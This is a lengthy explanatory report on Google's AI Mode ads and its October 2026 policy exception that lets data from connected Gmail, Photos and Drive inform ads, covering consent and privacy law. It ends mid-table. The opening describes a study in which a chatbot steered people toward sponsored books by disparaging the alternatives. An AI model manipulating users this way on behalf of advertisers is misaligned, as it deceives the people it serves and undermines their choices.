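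Google's explainers probably have less influence than that chatbot had, as long as they stay inside the ad. The chatbot's tactics most strongly associated with success were warning people about the unsponsored books and describing those books flatly and briefly. It almost always praised the sponsored books, but the praise had no clear association with people's choices. An explainer in a labelled box can only promote its own product, whereas a chatbot can criticize every alternative because it controls the whole conversation. The explainer would become far more persuasive if the main answer also began criticizing competing products, and readers would get no warning of that from the ad's "Sponsored" label.

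Disclosure may work better when it describes the chatbot's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Some participants saw a label before the chat identifying the chatbot as AI, some saw a disclosure of its intent, and a control group saw neither. Afterwards, 97.8% of those shown the AI label remembered it, compared with 79.1% of those shown the intent disclosure.

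Those recall rates look far better than the detection scores for the books, but 29.5% of the control group also "remembered" an AI label they had never seen, so people's memories of labels are evidently not very reliable. The participants also read the disclosure before they started, when they had nothing else to look at. In AI Mode, the label is one word beside a product, after an answer the person may only have skimmed. It identifies the ad as paid for, but readers have to work out for themselves that the text beside it may be meant to sell them something.

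The position of an ad matters too. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inserted the same short ad into 258 conversations before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People then made 18,576 judgments comparing the versions in pairs on six points, including naturalness and overall preference. The paper converts the overall preferences into scores for the four positions that add up to 1, so 0.25 would mean no particular preference.

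Without a label, people liked the ad best late in the answer, where it scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 after the answer. With a "Sponsored" label, they preferred the ad after the answer, by 0.364 to 0.252. An ad within an answer apparently reads smoothly as long as people don't know it is an ad. People also said they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad if it came after the answer.

This supports Google's usual practice of putting labelled ads at the end, and counts against moving them into the answer. It should apply reasonably well to AI Mode, since it concerns labelled ads next to an unchanged answer. But the ads were a sentence or two of text, not rows of pictures with prices, and people compared versions side by side, which they don't do in a real search. They also said which ad they would click if they had to choose one, so the results don't show how many would click any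 ad at all.

People had a poor opinion of such ads before most had seen any. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an exploratory survey of 48 people from April 2025, in which 64.6% found ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable. Many worried that hidden ads would influence them without their noticing. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, and the participants were judging an idea rather than a labelled product card.

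The book experiment is better evidence on trust because people had something to lose. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead, and they could decide again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. Among people who had used the search page, the share keeping their book barely changed. It fell by 3.2 percentage points among those whose chatbot had placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and by about 5 points among those whose chatbot had promoted the sponsored books. The fall was just as large for people who had seen the labels all along. The loss of trust was modest, since most people stuck with their choice.

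## What it means for an ad to be based on email or photos

Since 16 October 2026, Google has allowed itself to personalise ads with some of the data that people connect to Search, so a person's email may influence the ads they see. Google says it will not base ads "directly" on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but how much "directly" rules out depends on the steps between the email and the ad. The "Sponsored" label shows that somebody paid for an ad, but not whether the person's email had anything to do with it.

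### The Gmail pledge

For years, Google chose ads for people with free Gmail accounts by scanning their messages. In 2014 it added a passage about this to its terms of service, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Privacy concerns?*: "Our automated systems analyze your content (including e-mails)". Google said it did this to tailor ads, customise search results, and detect spam and malware. At the time, it was fighting a wiretapping lawsuit over the scanning and had argued that users agreed to it when they accepted the terms. A federal judge, Lucy Koh, had already rejected that argument (Inforrm, 2014), so Google may have added the passage to make its terms clearer.

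In June 2017 Google promised to stop using or scanning the messages in consumer accounts "for any ads personalization", as quoted in MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). Gmail kept its ads, and according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026), Google continued to choose them using other data, such as people's searches and YouTube activity. The pledge limited where Google could get its information but didn't limit how many ads it could show.

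Google also kept processing the messages for other purposes. A Google spokesperson told NBC that the company automatically extracted keywords from Gmail accounts for machine learning and other products. Pixel Envy's *Google's Revised Privacy Policy Still Permits It to Mine Users' Gmail Accounts*, relaying a report in The Outline, noted that some time after the announcement the privacy policy still contained the old permission to use Gmail for ads.

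Google eventually brought its policy in line with the pledge by adding a rule that it doesn't show "personalized ads based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". At its developer conference in May 2021, it repeated that it never used content from those apps for ads. Its strongest statement was on a page for the general public, *Ads that respect your privacy*. In April 2026, the page included the question of whether Google reads people's emails to show them ads, and the answer was "No", followed by "We never show you ads based on what you write in your emails."

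That is a much firmer commitment than the March statement about ads in AI Mode, which was qualified by "right now". It is therefore a stronger basis for accusing Google of breaking a promise in 2026. Google can reply that it made an exception only for people who choose to connect their apps. The strength of that reply depends on what those people understood they were choosing.

A few months before the change, Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* asked Google whether it used Personal Intelligence to target ads outside AI Mode, such as in ordinary searches. Allie Bodack, a spokesperson, answered that "that's not the case today." The article noted the word "today" and suggested keeping an eye on the policy's rule about Drive, Gmail and Photos.

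### The policy before and after 16 October

Google replaced its privacy policy twice in October. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the last three versions to 26 May, 1 October and 16 October. The two October versions differ on ads as follows:

| Subject | 1 October | 16 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content from Drive, Gmail and Photos | Google shows no personalised ads based on it | The same, "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services with personalised ads |
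| Data that people connect to Search | No sentence on using it for ads | Search may process some of it to personalise content, including ads |
| What ads draw on | "interests and activity" | "interests, activity, or personalized content from Google services" |

*The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* describes these changes, using Google's comparison of the two texts. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) also prints both versions of the rule.

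The exception is the change that made the news. The rule still applies to people who haven't connected anything, so someone who uses Gmail and ordinary Search has the same protection as in September. For people who have connected an app, the exception covers any Google service with personalised ads, including YouTube. Google may not intend to use a hotel booking to pick ads on YouTube, but this clause would not prevent it. Ghedin found the wording vague, "Probably on purpose".

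People can give Search or the Gemini app access to their Photos, Gmail and Drive, but Google's new sentence on connected data names only Search as a service that may process the data for ads. The sentence doesn't seem to cover someone who has connected Gmail to the Gemini app but not to Search. Google also limits the processing to "some of the data" but doesn't say which data.

The longer list of what ads draw on got less attention, though it may matter most in AI Mode. It includes "personalized content from Google services", which could refer to Discover, the feed of recommended articles in the Google app. But an AI Mode answer built around somebody's hotel booking is also personalised content from a Google service. If the phrase covers such answers, it would allow Google to choose an ad based on an answer even when the answer came from an email.

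Google names Drive in the policy, but *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* found on 1 November that Drive was not among the apps people could connect to Search. Three days later, Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, included Drive among the apps that Gemini and Search could go through. Both could be right if people could connect Drive to Gemini before they could connect it to Search. Google announced the Drive connection for AI Mode only on 23 November, so it apparently wrote the permission for Search before it had the feature.

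People could connect Calendar to AI Mode by November, and the ad test that the German trade press reported in October drew on it, but the rule named only Drive, Gmail and Photos. On a strict reading of the rule, Google needed no exception to use calendar entries for ads, and it would need none for the spending records in Wallet. On its public page, however, Google wrote of "apps like Drive, Gmail, and Photos", which most people would take to include their calendar.

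The exception may be irrelevant in some places because people there can't connect Gmail or Photos. According to MindLounge, Google's page excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the Personal Intelligence beta in late October, and an account in Poland had no way to connect either service. It is therefore doubtful that people in Germany could connect their inboxes, even though the trade press there covered the test. Nigeria and the United Kingdom are on Google's list for AI Mode ads, so people there may see ads that can't be based on their email.

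### What "directly" leaves out

Google explained the change in a statement that Ars Technica published on 23 October. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* reports that Google would keep matching ads to a person's query, interests and "the context of the response", but would not base them directly on the inbox or the photo library. Google repeats this assurance on its help page for Search, but adds that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from those sources to personalise a person's experience, and "That same info may be used to show you ads".

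The two texts are consistent if "directly" means that Google's ad systems don't use the inbox itself but may use what Search has derived from it. Google uses the word this way when it explains AI training on the same help page. It says Search services don't train generative models "directly" on the inbox or on images from the photo library, but do train them on the summaries, excerpts and inferences, after taking steps to reduce the personal information in them. Human reviewers also see a subset of this material, generally without the photos themselves, and Google disconnects it from the person's account before outside reviewers get it. Google still asks people not to connect apps containing anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

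"Not directly" is true, but in a narrower sense than many readers will assume. An excerpt is a piece of the email, and a "summary" can contain all of it, most likely when the email is as short as a hotel confirmation. Google admits this when it explains training and human review. It doesn't say so explicitly about ads, but "that same info" refers to summaries and excerpts, with no minimum for how much they must differ from the original.

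Even a proper summary may give an advertiser everything it could want. If Google knows that a family of four will be in Seattle from Friday to Sunday, it doesn't need the booking number or the cancellation terms to choose an ad. MindLounge makes the same point with other inferences, such as that someone is expecting a baby or looking for a job. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company Middle East that email is especially valuable because it reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, which often predict people's behavior better than their browsing does. The article also describes a demonstration of Spark, a Google AI agent, by David Pierce of The Verge. With access to Pierce's Gmail, the agent worked out the exact ages of two children and the dietary preferences of Pierce's wife.

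The limit has some value. An inbox holds thousands of messages that nobody will ever ask AI Mode about, such as old letters from friends, and those messages stay out of advertising if Google derives data only from what it needs for an answer. Fast Company Middle East took roughly this view before the change, and Ghedin did after it. But neither the new policy sentence nor the help page's answer on ads requires someone to ask a question before Google derives data. Connecting an app gives all Search services access to it, including Discover, where people scroll through recommendations without asking anything. Google could plausibly derive an interest from an email to fill that feed, and an advertiser could then benefit from it.

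### One hotel booking and four kinds of ad

Google illustrates the new policy with someone who asks Search about a recent hotel booking. Search uses details from an email to suggest things to do nearby. Google's example is about suggestions, but the same situation can illustrate ads. Suppose a parent has connected Gmail, and their inbox has a hotel confirmation for two adults and two children for a weekend in central Seattle. The parent asks AI Mode what the family can do near the hotel.

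| What Google matches the ad to | An ad the parent might see | Do Google's texts allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | A travel site with activities in many cities | Yes |
| An answer that used the email | A harbour cruise in Seattle | Yes |
| A stored inference | Children's suitcases, three weeks later | Yes in principle, but the limits are unclear |
| The email itself | A hire car in Seattle, before the parent has asked anything | No, according to Google's statement and help page; the policy alone is less clear |

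Google could choose the travel site's ad from the question alone. The question contains no city, dates or children, and Google would have the same reason to show the ad to anyone who asked it. This is an ordinary contextual ad, which the Gmail rule never prohibited. Only the arrangement Google described in March kept such ads from connected users in AI Mode.

An email can influence an ad through AI Mode's answer. AI Mode finds the confirmation for the Seattle hotel and recommends an aquarium and a ferry ride. If Google matches ads in AI Mode as it does in AI Overviews, its ad system then compares the available ads with both the question and the answer. The answer is about the Seattle waterfront, so an ad for a harbour cruise fits. The ad system doesn't need access to Gmail, so Google can truthfully say that it didn't base the ad directly on the inbox, but the parent would not have seen the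 cruise ad without the email. Google's statement covers this case, since it lists "the context of the response" among the things that ads are relevant to.

There is a reasonable defence of this ad. If the parent had typed "things to do with children near a waterfront hotel in Seattle", the same cruise might have appeared, and few people would have complained. The parent also plainly wanted Google to look up the booking, because the question makes no sense otherwise. The defence is weaker when people don't realise which personal data they are contributing. In the ice cream example from the January launch, a family asks for an itinerary and AI Mode suggests an ice cream parlour because of their selfies. An ad for a rival parlour would then be based on photos that nobody in the family had thought of as part of the question.

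An ad could also be based on a **stored inference**. Three weeks later, the parent searches for something unrelated and sees an ad for children's suitcases because Google has recorded that the family travels. This requires Google to keep information after the conversation ends, which it does. According to a Google support document cited by Fast Company Middle East, AI answers become part of a person's Search Services History, which Google uses to tailor recommendations and ads "across Google". So Google's documentation already described a way for an email to influence a later ad before October, when Google was still saying that it didn't use Gmail data that way. Since then, Google has listed inferences from connected apps among the information it may use to show ads.

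It is unclear whether Google would keep the city, the dates and the number of children, or only a general interest in family travel. It is also unclear whether it would use the inference for a day or for a year, and on Search alone or also on YouTube. MindLounge lists which inferences Google stores, and for how long, among the things nobody outside the company knows. The defence of the cruise ad doesn't apply here either, because the parent asked for help with one weekend, and an ad three weeks later doesn't help with that.

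**The email itself.** Here Google's ad system searches the inbox, finds the confirmation and shows an ad for a hire car in Seattle, although the parent has never mentioned the trip to AI Mode. This is close to what Google did in Gmail until 2017, and the company rules it out with the words "not directly". That exclusion appears in the statement and on the help page, but the word "directly" is missing from the privacy policy's rule. Google says there that it doesn't base personalised ads on people's content unless they make the data available, and this parent has made it available. The part of the assurance that matters most to worried users is therefore in the weaker place, because a help page is easier to change than a privacy policy.

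These distinctions explain why people can read the same texts and disagree about whether Google "uses Gmail for ads". *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* cites The Verge as reporting that connected users may now see ads based on the content of their email and photos. Sattelberg's headline was firmer. In the everyday sense of "based on", both the cruise and the suitcases qualify, since neither ad would have appeared without the email. Google's denial concerns only the hire car. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*, also stressed that Google isn't automatically scanning private emails to serve ads. That is correct as far as Google's texts go, but it doesn't address the cruise or the suitcases.

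The difference between the cruise and suitcase ads could also matter when people turn off personalised ads. Google tells them that they will still see ads, but less relevant ones. The suitcase ad should stop. Google could keep showing the cruise ad if it counts it as a contextual ad, matched to the answer on the screen. If Google counts it as based on "personalized content", the cruise ad should disappear too.

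Outsiders could test some of this. At the launch, 9to5Google described on-screen notes such as "Checking Connected Apps", Gmail and Photos icons beside the parts of an answer that drew on them, and a "Try without" option for regenerating the answer. A tester could ask the hotel question many times with the email and many times without it, and compare the ads. One pair of answers would prove little, because Google runs a new auction each time. But if Seattle cruises kept appearing only in answers that used the booking, the email must have played some part. To look for stored inferences, the tester would need to ask about the hotel from only one of two otherwise similar accounts, then ask both the same unrelated question some weeks later. Neither test could prove that Google never consults the inbox itself.

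Google's "Why this ad" feature is meant to spare people this work. In Google's example, someone learns that they are seeing a camera ad because they searched for cameras or visited photography websites. The feature would be far more useful if it showed the parent that the cruise ad was based on a hotel confirmation. Before the change, Lena Cohen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, complained to Fast Company Middle East that ordinary users could not tell how their emails might be linked to ad targeting. The help page now addresses part of that complaint, but only for users who find it.

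### Health, religion and other sensitive subjects

Google bans personalised ads that rely on certain sensitive categories, including a person's health, religion, race and sexual orientation. It repeats the ban on the help page for connected apps. An email from a clinic should therefore not lead to personalised ads for a treatment, even if Search has summarised the email. This restriction matters because inboxes contain many such emails, and some would be very valuable to advertisers.

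It is less clear what happens when the sensitive detail reaches the ad through the answer. Suppose the parent in Seattle asks where to eat near the hotel, and Gmail contains receipts from several kosher restaurants. AI Mode may well recommend kosher places, which would be helpful, and an ad for another kosher restaurant would fit that answer. If the ad is contextual, Google has matched it to a text about restaurants and has not targeted anyone by religion. To the parent, though, the ad appeared because Google inferred something about the family's religion from their email. Google's ban on personalised ads in this category ought to cover the ad, but whether it does depends on how Google classifies ads matched to personalised answers.

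The list leaves out some delicate subjects. On its public page, Google says people can choose to see fewer ads about pregnancy and parenting, dating, alcohol, gambling and weight loss. They have to make that choice themselves, whereas Google excludes religion automatically. An inference that someone is pregnant could count as health information, which Google also excludes, or only as an interest in baby clothes.

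Ordinary data can also reveal sensitive facts that people haven't stated. MindLounge describes a 2013 study in which researchers at Cambridge had the Facebook likes, demographic details and psychological test results of about 58,000 volunteers. Using only the likes, a simple algorithm could tell gay men from straight men in 88% of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. It could also predict religious views, substance use and whether a person's parents had separated. The volunteers didn't represent the whole population, and the algorithm would still get many people wrong.

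Language models have made this kind of guessing cheap. In a 2024 study, also described by MindLounge, a team at ETH Zurich gave models ordinary Reddit posts and had them infer the writers' location, income, sex and other attributes. The models were right up to 85% of the time on the first guess and up to 95% within three guesses, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using people. Anonymising the posts gave little protection. Emails differ from public posts and probably reveal more, since receipts and bookings state much of what a model would have to guess from a Reddit comment.

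Neither study tested Google's ad systems, so neither is evidence that Google makes these inferences, but both show why a ban on targeting by category is only partly effective. Google can refuse to use the label "religion" and still show an ad to mostly religious people, because its systems have learned that people who buy certain books or visit certain towns tend to click on it. MindLounge adds that a ban on using such inferences doesn't stop a model from making them, and that the 2013 algorithm was best at predicting exactly the traits that Google excludes.

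### What advertisers receive, and what a click can reveal

Google says on its help page that advertisers cannot get into a person's inbox or photo library, and on its page for the public that it never sells personal information. Sood adds that Google doesn't give advertisers identifying details, such as a name or an email address, without the person's permission. In the Seattle example, the cruise company supplies an ad and a bid, and Google decides who sees the ad. The company never receives the hotel confirmation or a summary of it.

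Google has a commercial reason not to share the inferences with advertisers. If advertisers had them, they could use them on other companies' websites and would need Google less. The fear that Google will give people's emails to shops is therefore probably the least justified one about the October change. These assurances don't address the parent's privacy from Google itself.

Advertisers learn something about a person who clicks an ad, because the click takes the person to the advertiser's site. A business generally knows which ad a visitor came from. If it also knows what kind of people Google showed that ad to, it can infer that the visitor is probably one of them.

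Suppose Google let a suitcase shop aim an ad at people whose email suggests they have a hotel stay coming up. Suppose also that 5% of the shop's usual visitors have such a stay coming up, and that Google's inference is right 90% of the time. A visitor who arrives through the aimed ad then has about a 90% chance of an upcoming stay, compared with about 5% for one who arrives through the shop's ordinary ad. If the visitor buys a suitcase and enters a name and address, the shop can link the inference to a real person. It would know that this household will probably be away soon, even though Google has disclosed no email and the customer hasn't mentioned a trip.

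Google has not offered advertisers such an audience in the new policy wording or its statement. In the campaigns that reach AI Mode, Google does much of the matching itself, and the shop often can't tell why a particular person saw its ad. Advertisers therefore learn much less from a click. The shop learns that the visitor was interested in suitcases, which it could have guessed. The cruise company learns that someone is interested in Seattle, as it would from anyone who found its site through a page of links.

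The risk would grow if Google let advertisers choose audiences by what it has inferred from connected apps, or reported results separately for those audiences. It would also grow as ads became more specific. An ad for harbour cruises could reach all sorts of people, but one for a hotel beside a hospital would reach mostly patients' families. The hotel could learn something about a relative's health from a click on that ad, even if Google had followed its rule and matched the ad only to the words on the screen.

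## What people agree to when they connect an app, and how they can withdraw

Google's main defence of using connected data for ads is that connecting an app is optional. This is true and matters a good deal, because people who object can leave Gmail and Photos unconnected and still use AI Mode. But people who connected an app before 16 October 2026 did so while Google's privacy policy ruled out ads based on their email, and Google doesn't seem to have asked them again. People who change their minds also need to change more than one setting, because disconnecting an app doesn't delete what Search has already saved from it.

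### Where people can connect apps and also see ads

Consent to these ads is a practical problem only in countries where AI Mode has both connected apps and ads. Google began showing the ads outside the United States at the end of October, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Google brings AI Mode advertisements to more countries*. Of the ten new countries, only Nigeria was on Google's October list of places where people couldn't connect their apps, so the problem applies in the United States and the other nine.

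People in the European Union don't have the ads or, going by that list, the connected apps. Germany is also missing from the list of countries for the newest connections, Wallet and Drive, according to *Google verknüpft AI Mode mit Wallet und Drive* (Seyfferth, 2026). Europe's data protection rules are stricter than American ones, but most of the people they protect can't currently use the feature.

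The October test of ads for connected users could only have run in the United States, so Americans still had the most at stake in December 2026.

### What Google told people before they connected

Google has called the feature "strictly opt-in". But people can only opt in to something they know about, so what Google told them when they connected an app matters.

In mid-April, Google's help page for connected apps included warnings about AI training and human reviewers but didn't mention ads. A careful reader would have weighed better answers against training and human review, with no reason to think about advertising. By November, Google had added the sentence saying that the same information may be used for ads.

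Google said on the April page that the "Google Workspace" connection covered only Gmail at that point but would later include other apps such as Calendar and Drive. Someone who connected it so that AI Mode could find a flight confirmation was therefore also giving permission for documents that AI Mode couldn't yet read.

Google already used Search Services History to personalise ads, and Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* says that this history can include data from connected apps. A very diligent reader might therefore have expected the ads. But a reader that careful would also have checked the privacy policy, found Google's rule against basing personalised ads on Drive, Gmail or Photos, and sensibly believed it.

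Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* opens with the sentence "Your personal data in Google Photos is never used for ads." Further down, Google repeats this but makes an exception for people who make the data available to other services that support ads, for example by connecting Photos to Search. The exception was apparently on the page by 24 June, nearly four months before Google put a similar one in its privacy policy. If so, the two texts were inconsistent all summer. The early exception suggests that somebody at Google was preparing for the change by early summer, but it isn't evidence that Google was already using photos for ads. A spokesperson said around then that Google wasn't using Gmail that way.

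Most people read none of these pages and rely on the news or the connection prompt. At the launch, PhoneArena's *Google Search’s AI Mode just got a new superpower* reported that Google had promised not to use the data to show ads or to train its public AI models. The part about training is hard to reconcile with the help page. The article is good evidence of what an interested reader could have believed when connecting an app, though not of what Google promised.

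The prompt people saw in November was no clearer. *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2026) shows a pop-up in AI Mode headed "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence", with a button to continue. The pop-up invites people to connect more apps "all while safeguarding your info", and adds, "You're in control and can change this anytime." The text Schwartz quotes doesn't mention ads, but his screenshot shows only the first screen, so Google may mention them on a later one.

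Schwartz found the pop-up "a bit extreme". Google had also used pop-ups to promote the feature in the Gemini app, and Fast Company Middle East had warned months earlier that people might turn it on without fully understanding the implications. The November wording makes this more likely. "Safeguarding your info" is defensible if it means advertisers never receive the emails, but few people would guess from it that the emails can influence ads. Google's Photos page already has a plain sentence about this that would fit on the pop-up.

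### People who connected before October

In the version of its privacy policy that took effect on 2 April, Google said it would not reduce people's rights under the policy "without your explicit consent" and would give more prominent notice of significant changes, including by email for some services. In a version in force before the October change, Google also said it would ask for consent before using information for a purpose the policy didn't cover.

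The commitment about new purposes is weaker than it sounds because Google writes the policy and can add a purpose to it. The commitment not to reduce people's rights is harder to avoid. Google could argue that the sentence about Gmail described its practice and didn't give anyone a right, or that nobody loses anything unless they choose to connect an app. But someone who had connected in the spring had the protection of that sentence on 15 October and lost it the next day without doing anything, which most people would call a reduction in their rights.

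Google doesn't appear to have asked these people for consent. Shah wrote in November that most people wouldn't have agreed to the ad clause "if Google had actually asked". The press also took about a week to notice the new policy, which would be surprising if Google had emailed every connected user about it. Google may have sent a notice that nobody wrote about.

Google did something similar with its other Search settings in 2026. According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, it split the old controls into two new ones, Search Services History and Personalised Recommendations, and based them on people's earlier choices. If the old settings were on, the new ones are on too. Carrying choices over this way is reasonable when a setting does roughly what it did before, but it is a poor way to handle connected apps, because the consequences of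 connecting them have changed.

Americans who connected Gmail in April had less warning about ads than those who accepted the pop-up in November. In April, Google's policy said it wouldn't base ads on their email, its help page warned them only about training and reviewers, and AI Mode showed them no ads. By November, the policy contained the exception, the help page mentioned ads, and several technology sites had covered the change.

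Google can fairly say that Daniel could have found out about the ads. But his consent is weak if the screens he clicked through never mentioned them, because people shouldn't have to read technology news to learn what a button does. Maya, however, had checked the right document and found the opposite answer there. Google can say at most that she has stayed connected since October, which means little unless Google told her about the change.

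Google could easily use a pop-up in AI Mode to tell people like Maya, who connected before 16 October, that their data may now shape ads, and ask whether they want to stay connected. It 
used a pop-up there in November to get people to connect more apps.

### Whether agreeing to better answers covers ads

Even if Google had told everyone everything, a person who lets it read their email to answer questions may not have agreed to its using that information to choose ads that might interest them. Sood says these uses are different, and that people who are comfortable with the first may be unhappy about the second.

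Data protection law has a rule called purpose limitation. A company that collects data for one purpose may use it for another only if the new purpose is close to the original one or the person agrees. For example, a pharmacy that has a customer's address for deliveries can use it to warn them about a medicine recall, but it can't give the address to its sister company to sell them life insurance without the customer's agreement.

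Google invited people to connect their apps so that AI Mode could tailor its responses to them. AI Mode does this when it uses a family's hotel confirmation to suggest a nearby aquarium. An ad for children's suitcases three weeks later has a different purpose, which is to help a shop find customers and earn Google money. An ad for a harbour cruise below the aquarium suggestion is harder to classify, because it appears in reply to the same request and the family might welcome it, though the answer would have been complete without it.

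A weakness of purpose limitation is that the company states the purpose. If Google had invited people from the start to connect Gmail for "tailored answers and ads", ads would have been part of the original purpose. The rule therefore helps Maya much more than it helps Daniel, assuming Google told Daniel about the ads where he was likely to see it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has proposed a test that doesn't depend so much on the company's wording. Her theory, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. She describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. A patient who tells a doctor about a bad back doesn't mind if the doctor tells a surgeon, because that is how medicine works. If the doctor gives the same information to the patient's employer,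 the recipient and the terms have changed, and the patient has good reason to be angry.

In the Seattle example, a hotel sends a parent a confirmation so that the family can check in. The parent then lets Search read it to plan a weekend. Search is a new recipient and planning is a new use, but the parent asked for both. If Google then uses the booking to choose ads, the information is the same, but it now helps companies reach people who are about to travel, which neither the hotel nor the parent had in mind when they shared it.

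Nissenbaum's test also covers people the account holder can't consent for. An inbox contains other people's messages, and a photo library contains their faces. Google says in its Photos privacy hub that it may guess the ages and locations of the people who appear most often, and infer things about the user's life. When the user connects Photos to another Google service, that service's policies apply to the photos and to "related insights". A friend who wrote about a divorce hasn't pressed "Connect", and neither have the children in the holiday pictures. But this was already a problem when AI Mode used the data only for answers, and with the old Gmail ads.

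Those old ads are the best argument against applying the theory too strictly. Google partly funded Gmail by scanning email for ads for most of the service's first 13 years, so a defender could say that the norm was never very firm. But Google then spent nine years telling people that it had stopped. It largely created the expectation that email stays out of ads, and people were right to have that expectation in April. Nissenbaum also accepts that norms can change for good reasons, such as when a new flow of information serves people better than the old one. Google would have to show that ads informed by email do this. It says they are more relevant, which benefits users but perhaps benefits advertisers more.

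Google's defenders also reply that search ads have always used personal signals. Google gives the example of a person who searches for mountain bikes and then sees ads for sports equipment on YouTube. Someone who has searched for Seattle hotels four times this week has revealed nearly as much to Google as they would through a booking email. This is a good reason to think the extra loss of privacy is sometimes small, but it is less convincing for the inbox as a whole. People know that Google will read the searches they type, whereas their emails come from hotels, friends and clinics. If email added little to what Google already knew, Google would also have had little reason to make the exception.

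People can also decline to connect their apps, which is a strong point in Google's favor. Google tells them they can use AI Mode without connecting anything, so they lose only some convenience by refusing. Many online services offer much worse terms.

But there seems to be no switch that lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail for answers while keeping Gmail out of ads. Turning off personalised ads altogether comes close, but it also stops Google from using people's ordinary searches to personalise ads, a use they may not mind. Google could offer a separate tick box for ads based on connected apps. Without one, we can infer that someone who connects Gmail wanted the answers, but almost nothing about what they think of the ads.

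### What the law requires

#### Europe

Under the purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes. It may not then use the data for an incompatible purpose unless the person consents or a law allows it. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. Ads based on email would do badly on most of these points, because they are only loosely related to answering questions and inboxes contain medical letters and bank statements. Google's ban on ads based on health or religion would count in its favour as a safeguard.

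Google would almost certainly need users' consent to personalise ads in the EU. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company's commercial interest couldn't justify personalised advertising without the user's consent. Google says in the European part of its policy that it asks for consent when it personalises ads. Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific, so a single button that covered both better answers and ads could be challenged.

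People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Connecting an app starts with a blue button on a pop-up. Shah counted six steps through the account settings to disconnect one, and disconnecting leaves saved data that Google can still use for ads. A European regulator would probably object to the saved data more than to the number of steps, because a person who withdraws consent can normally require the company to erase data it held only because of that consent.

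The Digital Markets Act adds a rule for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Google is one of them, and the Act covers Search. Google may not combine personal data from Search with data from its other services unless the person has been given a specific choice and has consented. This is why Google lets people in the EU decide which of its services stay linked. If a person refuses, Google may not ask again for the same purpose more than once in a year, which would limit pop-ups like the one in November.

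These laws may well be part of the reason Europeans can't connect their apps. But the Digital Markets Act can't be the whole explanation, because Google's October list also excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, where the Act doesn't apply.

#### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Maya's main protection is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has long held that a company may not apply an important change in its privacy policy to data it has already collected unless people clearly agree. It first brought such a case in 2004, against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share its customers' information, then rented it out to marketers and rewrote its policy. In February 2024 the FTC's staff warned companies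 that quietly changing their terms to use people's data for AI could also be unfair or deceptive.

Maya's case resembles these. Google made an unqualified statement about her email, then added an exception after she had connected it. Google would probably answer that the new policy isn't retroactive because it only applies to what Search does after 16 October. That would be fair if Google excluded everything Search had saved before then, but it is unclear whether it does. According to Shah, people who disconnect an app see a warning that Google can still use existing data for ads, and Shah doesn't mention any limit to data saved since October.

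In 2010 Google used Gmail to launch a social network called Buzz, and the FTC accused it of using people's Gmail information for a new purpose without the consent it had promised to seek. The settlement, which runs into the 2030s, forbids Google to misrepresent its privacy practices and requires clear consent before some new kinds of sharing with outsiders. The sharing rule probably doesn't apply here, because Google says advertisers don't receive the data. The misrepresentation rule could apply if Google kept telling the public that it never bases ads on email. The FTC would have to act in either case, because individuals can't sue under the law it enforces.

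California gives its residents somewhat more protection. State law allows companies to use personal information only in ways that fit the purpose for which they collected it or the setting in which they collected it. This is a weaker form of purpose limitation, but it applies where people can both connect Gmail and see the ads.

#### Other countries

Canada's federal privacy law requires a company to tell people about a new purpose and get their consent before it uses information it already holds in that way. Australian law lets a company use data for a second purpose if people would reasonably expect it and the purpose is related to the first. If Google shows ads based on email to people in either country who connected an app before October, these rules may matter sooner than Europe's GDPR.

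#### Complaints and responses

As of early December 2026, no formal complaint about the October change or response from a regulator seems to be public. This is only weak evidence that regulators are unconcerned, because complaints and early inquiries often stay private for months.

The clearest criticism from a privacy group came before the change, from Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. She told Fast Company Middle East that new features often give companies new ways to collect or misuse personal data, and she asked for more transparency. After the change, the technology press mostly published instructions for opting out.

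### What each setting does

The instructions are useful, but the settings overlap and none of them removes ads from AI Mode. Google is also renaming the settings, so some people will still see Web & App Activity where others see Search Services History.

To disconnect an app from Search, a person opens their Google Account, chooses "Data & privacy" and then "Personalization settings", and goes to the page for managing Personalised Recommendations in Search services. "Connected Content Apps" is under "Additional Personal Intelligence", with separate buttons for Google Workspace and Google Photos. Sattelberg wrote that people can't opt out "with disabling Personal Intelligence", which would mean that disabling it doesn't opt them out, but he almost certainly meant "without".

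| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
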